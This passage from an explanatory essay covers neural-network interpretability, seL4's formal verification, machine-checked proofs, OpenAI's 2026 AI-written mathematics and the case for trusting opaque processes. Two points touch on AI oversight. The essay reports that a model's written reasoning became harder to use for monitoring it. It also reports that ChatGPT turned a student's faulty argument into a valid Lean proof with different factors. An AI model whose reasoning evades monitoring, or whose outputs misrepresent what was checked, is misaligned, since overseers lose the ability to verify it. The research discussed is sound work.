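|---|---|---|---|
| A | at least one switch is up | both switches are up | the first signal is on and the second is off |
| B | only the left switch is up | only the right switch is up | at least one signal is on |

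A and B describe different internal workings, but nobody can tell them apart by flipping the switches. If somebody forces the second signal to stay off, the lamp will be on under A and off under B when both switches are up.

An engineer could do this experiment to find out which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues' result is more troubling because they found several explanations even when they compared algorithms with the inside of the network. Researchers who stop at the first explanation that passes their tests may therefore wrongly predict the result of a test they haven't done.

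People may still be able to understand these networks. If two explanations agree on every what-if question, someone who understands either one can answer all of them. If they disagree on some questions, researchers can in principle test which is right, though there may be too many such questions to test in practice. Nanda and colleagues reduced the risk of accepting a wrong explanation by checking the weights, the activity of individual units, and the effects of removing or replacing parts of the calculation.

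### Do different learners find the same concepts?

People would have a better chance of understanding any network if all good learners ended up with similar concepts. The AI researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that most details of a system make no difference far away, and that the few that do can be summarised briefly. For example, someone predicting how hard a gas pushes on a piston needs to know its pressure, but not the position of each molecule. Any learner with limited memory that needs to make this prediction would have a reason to discover pressure. Wentworth expects that people already use many of the resulting concepts.

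In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that as networks improve, their representations of the world become more alike, because they are all learning about the same world. They tested this with about 1,000 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others most similar to it in a vision network's representation, and compared these with the ten whose captions were most similar in a language model's representation. The overlap was larger for better language models, but it reached only about 16 per cent, or 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 16 per cent counts as strong agreement.

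Later results are mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one text model's internal lists of numbers into another's, without any examples of the same text processed by both models. This would be very hard if the two models had organised their information in unrelated ways. But Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued in 2026 that some measures of similarity go up just because networks get bigger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, although the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different networks.

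A network's design can affect which method it learns for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, a kind of network that produces pictures. The model learned to add numbers given as images, and it used trigonometric identities to do so. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention layers can learn modular addition by algorithms that don't rely on those identities.

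Networks that learn the same concepts as each other may also not share those concepts with people. Most language models learn from text that people wrote, so we would expect them to pick up human concepts. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is a better test, and its concepts overlap only partly with those of chess players.

People can understand concepts they wouldn't have used themselves. Few people would add 70 and 60 by turning them into angles, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method. The remainder claim therefore doesn't require networks to use the same methods as people, as long as people can learn the networks' methods.

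### Should anyone aim for complete understanding?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain networks completely. Gao and colleagues write that their ultimate goal is to understand all of a model's computations. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use them to learn which circuits to look for in larger models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more practical target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted interpretability research to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

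Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who worked out the addition network, has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it now chooses problems that matter for making AI safe, tries simple methods first and measures whether they help. Earlier that year, the team had tested whether features like those in Anthropic's diagrams could help detect harmful requests. A much simpler detector, which takes a weighted sum of a layer's numbers, did better.

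Another simple method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to use for checking what the model was doing.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that it is a mistake to try to explain neural networks by building up from units and connections. They say that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to explain such a system by tracking its smallest components. They doubt that anyone could compress a multi-terabyte model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across many units that correspond to something like honesty, and find out how changing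 these patterns changes the model's behaviour.

The argument about compression is strong against the hope of understanding everything in a large model, but weaker against studying particular circuits, because a person can understand how a model closes a quotation mark without understanding the rest of it. The weather is also a mixed example, because meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, but their physical models do start from laws about how small parcels of air push on each other and exchange heat.

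The three groups disagree less about the remainder claim than about which aspects of a network are worth studying. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect people to learn something useful from large-scale patterns. But a researcher who finds that strengthening one pattern makes a model more truthful may still not know why. Like the sailors who used the London Bridge table, she couldn't be sure that the pattern would work in a situation she hadn't tried.

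## Can an understandable part be built in on purpose?

Unlike someone who studies a brain or a trained network, an engineer who designs a system can choose its parts. She can make one part simple enough to check, and arrange the system so that its safety depends only on that part.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the engineer only has to check her own program, not every possible one. If she needs a loop that stops, she can write one that counts down from 100 to 0, and avoid loops like Antihydra's.

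In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to programs from strangers, in a scheme called proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. It rejects any program without a valid proof, including some that are safe, so it never has to work out whether an unproved program is safe.

### The seL4 kernel

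An operating system's kernel is the part with unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel that keeps programs apart, passes messages between them, and leaves almost everything else, including the software that controls devices, to ordinary programs.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel matches a specification of what the kernel should do.

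| | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 lines | 4 months for one person |
| Kernel, including a prototype | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 |

The specification describes the effect of each request to the kernel, but not how the kernel produces it. The team also wrote a more detailed version that explains how. They then proved that the detailed version allows everything the C code can do, and that the specification allows everything the detailed version can do.

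Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every request. For example, the kernel keeps some records in lists where each item points to the next one and the previous one. If item A points forward to B, then B must point back to A. Adding an item briefly breaks this rule, so the team had to prove that the kernel always restores it and that no other operation breaks it.

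Before this work started in earnest on the C code, people using and adapting the kernel had found 16 defects in it. The proof effort found another 144. In one, the hardware used 255 to signal that no device needed attention, but the code tested for 0.

If the proof's assumptions hold, no program running on seL4 can make it crash or loop forever. In 2009 the team assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel were correct. They also trusted the compiler, which turns C into machine code, but on some processors a tool now checks its output. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that no device overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory. Another proof shows that programs can't read each other's secrets, but it doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long another one takes.

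The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. People have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that the proof made a difference.

The specification could also be wrong. If it allowed any program to switch off the machine, a kernel that allowed this would still meet the specification. Klein and colleagues accept this, but point out that the specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and easier to reason about.

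Nobody on the team could keep the whole proof in mind. Printed out, the proof would make a stack of paper about half a metre high, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. But people can understand the specification and use it to work out what the kernel would do if a program asked for memory it had no right to use. The designers made sure that people could understand this important aspect of the kernel.

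This doesn't automatically extend to whatever runs on the kernel. A carmaker could use seL4 to stop a neural network that monitors the road from overwriting the program that controls the brakes. But if the network is allowed to request braking and misidentifies a shadow as a child, the kernel will still deliver the request.

The method has also taken a lot of work. Adding a simple new request to seL4 took a day of programming and less than a week of work on the proof. A larger set of features took several months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody designed it with a proof in mind.

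### Proofs that nobody reads

Some mathematical proofs are too big for anyone to check by hand. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which they checked with more than 1,000 hours of computer time. Some mathematicians doubted whether this was a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner settled most of these doubts with a version of about 60,000 lines that Coq, a proof-checking program, could check.

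A much longer proof comes from Ramsey theory. Suppose we want to colour every whole number from 1 up to some limit red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, as 3, 4 and 5 do. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about $10^{2355}$ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so they used a program that ruled out huge groups of colourings at once and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

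Each line of the proof rules out some combination of colours. For example, one can show that 5 and 13 are never both red while 9 and 15 are both blue:

1. Suppose they are. Since $5^2 + 12^2 = 13^2$, the number 12 can't be red.
2. Since $9^2 + 12^2 = 15^2$, it can't be blue either.
3. So 12 has no possible colour, and the combination is impossible.

A checking program can test each line in roughly this way, by supposing that the line is false and following the forced colours until they clash. It can use earlier lines as well as the original equations. The checker will reject any line that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter how the first program found the lines or whether that program has mistakes. In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct in Coq.

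People who understand the checker have excellent reason to believe that the limit is 7,825, but they can't explain why it isn't 7,000 or 10,000. They would need a new proof to find out what happens with three colours.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, mostly written by an unreleased AI model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems to try.

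Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives 42 per cent of the main results, a figure from OpenAI's repository. The two figures may count different things, and OpenAI had said it would add more Lean proofs over time.

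The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of an incorrect plus or minus sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Mowshowitz notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among those no computer has checked.

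A Lean proof can show that a result is correct even if nobody understands it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a colleague found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She says he would have binned it if he had received it as a journal editor.

Mathematicians had the same trouble with a 166-page proof that OpenAI published in September. It shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. James Maynard of Oxford says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

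Some of this is just bad writing, which people or better models can fix. Human proofs can be hard to understand too. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into a form a computer could check. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had ever fully understood the proof, and the company found 96 minor errors in 47 of the published papers.

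But even a good explanation may come much later than the answer. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's October proofs simplified his own research. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), he told the Financial Times that he still didn't know whether anybody understood the proof. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani, says it is important to know both what an answer is and why it is right.

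### Checking the right statement

When a computer accepts a Lean proof, people still have to check that it proves what they think it does. Suppose a student tries to show that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$ by factorising it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and saying that neither factor can be negative. Her factorisation is wrong, and so is her claim about the factors, since $x-1$ is negative when $x = 0$. The statement is still true, because the correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave this faulty argument to ChatGPT and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the student's argument was right.

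Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written version requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so it proves less. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But a solution in Lean doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct, and people would need the written version to find out why the theorem is true.

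Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is in general even harder than the halting problem. People can still check a particular translation or write a text with fewer ambiguities.

Sometimes people disagree about the theorem itself. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. The Lean version is about a million lines long, and five physicists checked that its statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists also had a 1,147-page written version, which they did "not claim to fully understand".

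But the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved less than it claimed. The official description of the problem excludes proofs that show some limiting theory exists without establishing enough of its properties, and he says OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Lean can't settle this dispute, because it's about what the problem asks. The seL4 team faced the same difficulty, since somebody had to read the specification and decide whether it described the kernel they wanted.

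### Proofs about neural networks

Similar proofs about neural networks would be useful, but training doesn't produce a network that is easy to reason about. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried to use explanations of how a network works to prove how often the network is right.

Researchers trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. One way to prove such a network's accuracy is to try every possible list. This is easy for lists of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, because there are about 17 million of them. With 20 numbers, there would be about $10^{36}$ lists, which is too many to try.

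An explanation can shorten the proof. Roughly, these networks pay the most attention to the largest number and then copy what they pay attention to. A proof can therefore take each possible largest number and check whether the network would still pick it alongside the other numbers most likely to cause a mistake, instead of trying every list. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs. They could also judge an explanation by how close the accuracy they could prove with it was to the network's real accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends testing explanations obtained by other methods this way.

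The main obstacle was that an explanation never fits a trained network exactly. Suppose 100 small errors of 0.01 each affect the network's output. If their signs are random, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of around 0.1. But if nobody can explain the errors, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1. A total that large may be enough to change the network's answer, even though it almost never occurs. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

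Their networks had one attention layer and no other layers. Later in 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues used the same approach on networks with one hidden layer, which had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. For 45 per cent of the networks, the team could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy in about a third of the time it would take to try every pair.

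This is a long way from a language model with billions of weights. It is also unclear what to try to prove about such a model, since nobody has formally defined a good reply in a conversation.

People can sometimes avoid this problem by checking a network's answer instead of the network. A delivery company doesn't need to know how a network found a route if a short program can confirm that the route visits every stop and is less than 100 km long. OpenAI used Lean in the same way. But no simple program can check whether a letter to a customer is tactful or a medical diagnosis is right.

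### Relying on a process nobody can follow

When no such check is available, people have to decide whether to trust a process they can't follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know every step that bears on whether to accept its result. He calls it essentially opaque if, given her nature, she couldn't know them all. The 200-terabyte proof seems essentially opaque to any human, because reading it at 25 characters a second without sleep would take about 250,000 years.

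In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in relying on an opaque computer simulation if it usually gives correct results. They based this on Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a theory of knowledge under which people are justified in trusting their eyesight, for example, even if they know nothing about the retina. To judge whether a simulation is reliable, Durán and Formanek consider its track record, whether its builders have tested it against known solutions and experiments, whether its results stay much the same when its assumptions change slightly, and whether experts support the way it works.

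Their view fits how people use calculators, weather forecasts and many medicines, and it explains how someone can reasonably accept that a number is right without understanding why. But a process can be reliable in one set of conditions and fail in another. Suppose an AI system has handled 1,000 cases without a mistake. If its true error rate were more than 0.3 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of making none. But this limit applies to future cases only if the 1,000 cases are a fair sample of them.

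In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance system used software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket picked up sideways speed faster, and a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software had room to store. Durán and Formanek could fairly reply that nobody had tested the software on Ariane 5's flight path, so its record on another rocket wasn't enough. But engineers can only run the right tests if they know which differences matter. They could have found this one by reading the code, but with an opaque process they may have no way of knowing which differences matter until it fails.

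A proof that the software worked would have needed the assumption that the number stayed below 32,768, which engineers could have compared with the new rocket's expected flight. People who accept a machine-checked proof also rely on a record, since they trust the checker and its computer partly because both have worked before. But a checker applies the same few rules to every proof, whether it is about maps, Pythagorean triples or a kernel, so its record on old theorems is good evidence about new ones. A neural network may respond to an unfamiliar case in a way that none of its earlier successes tested.
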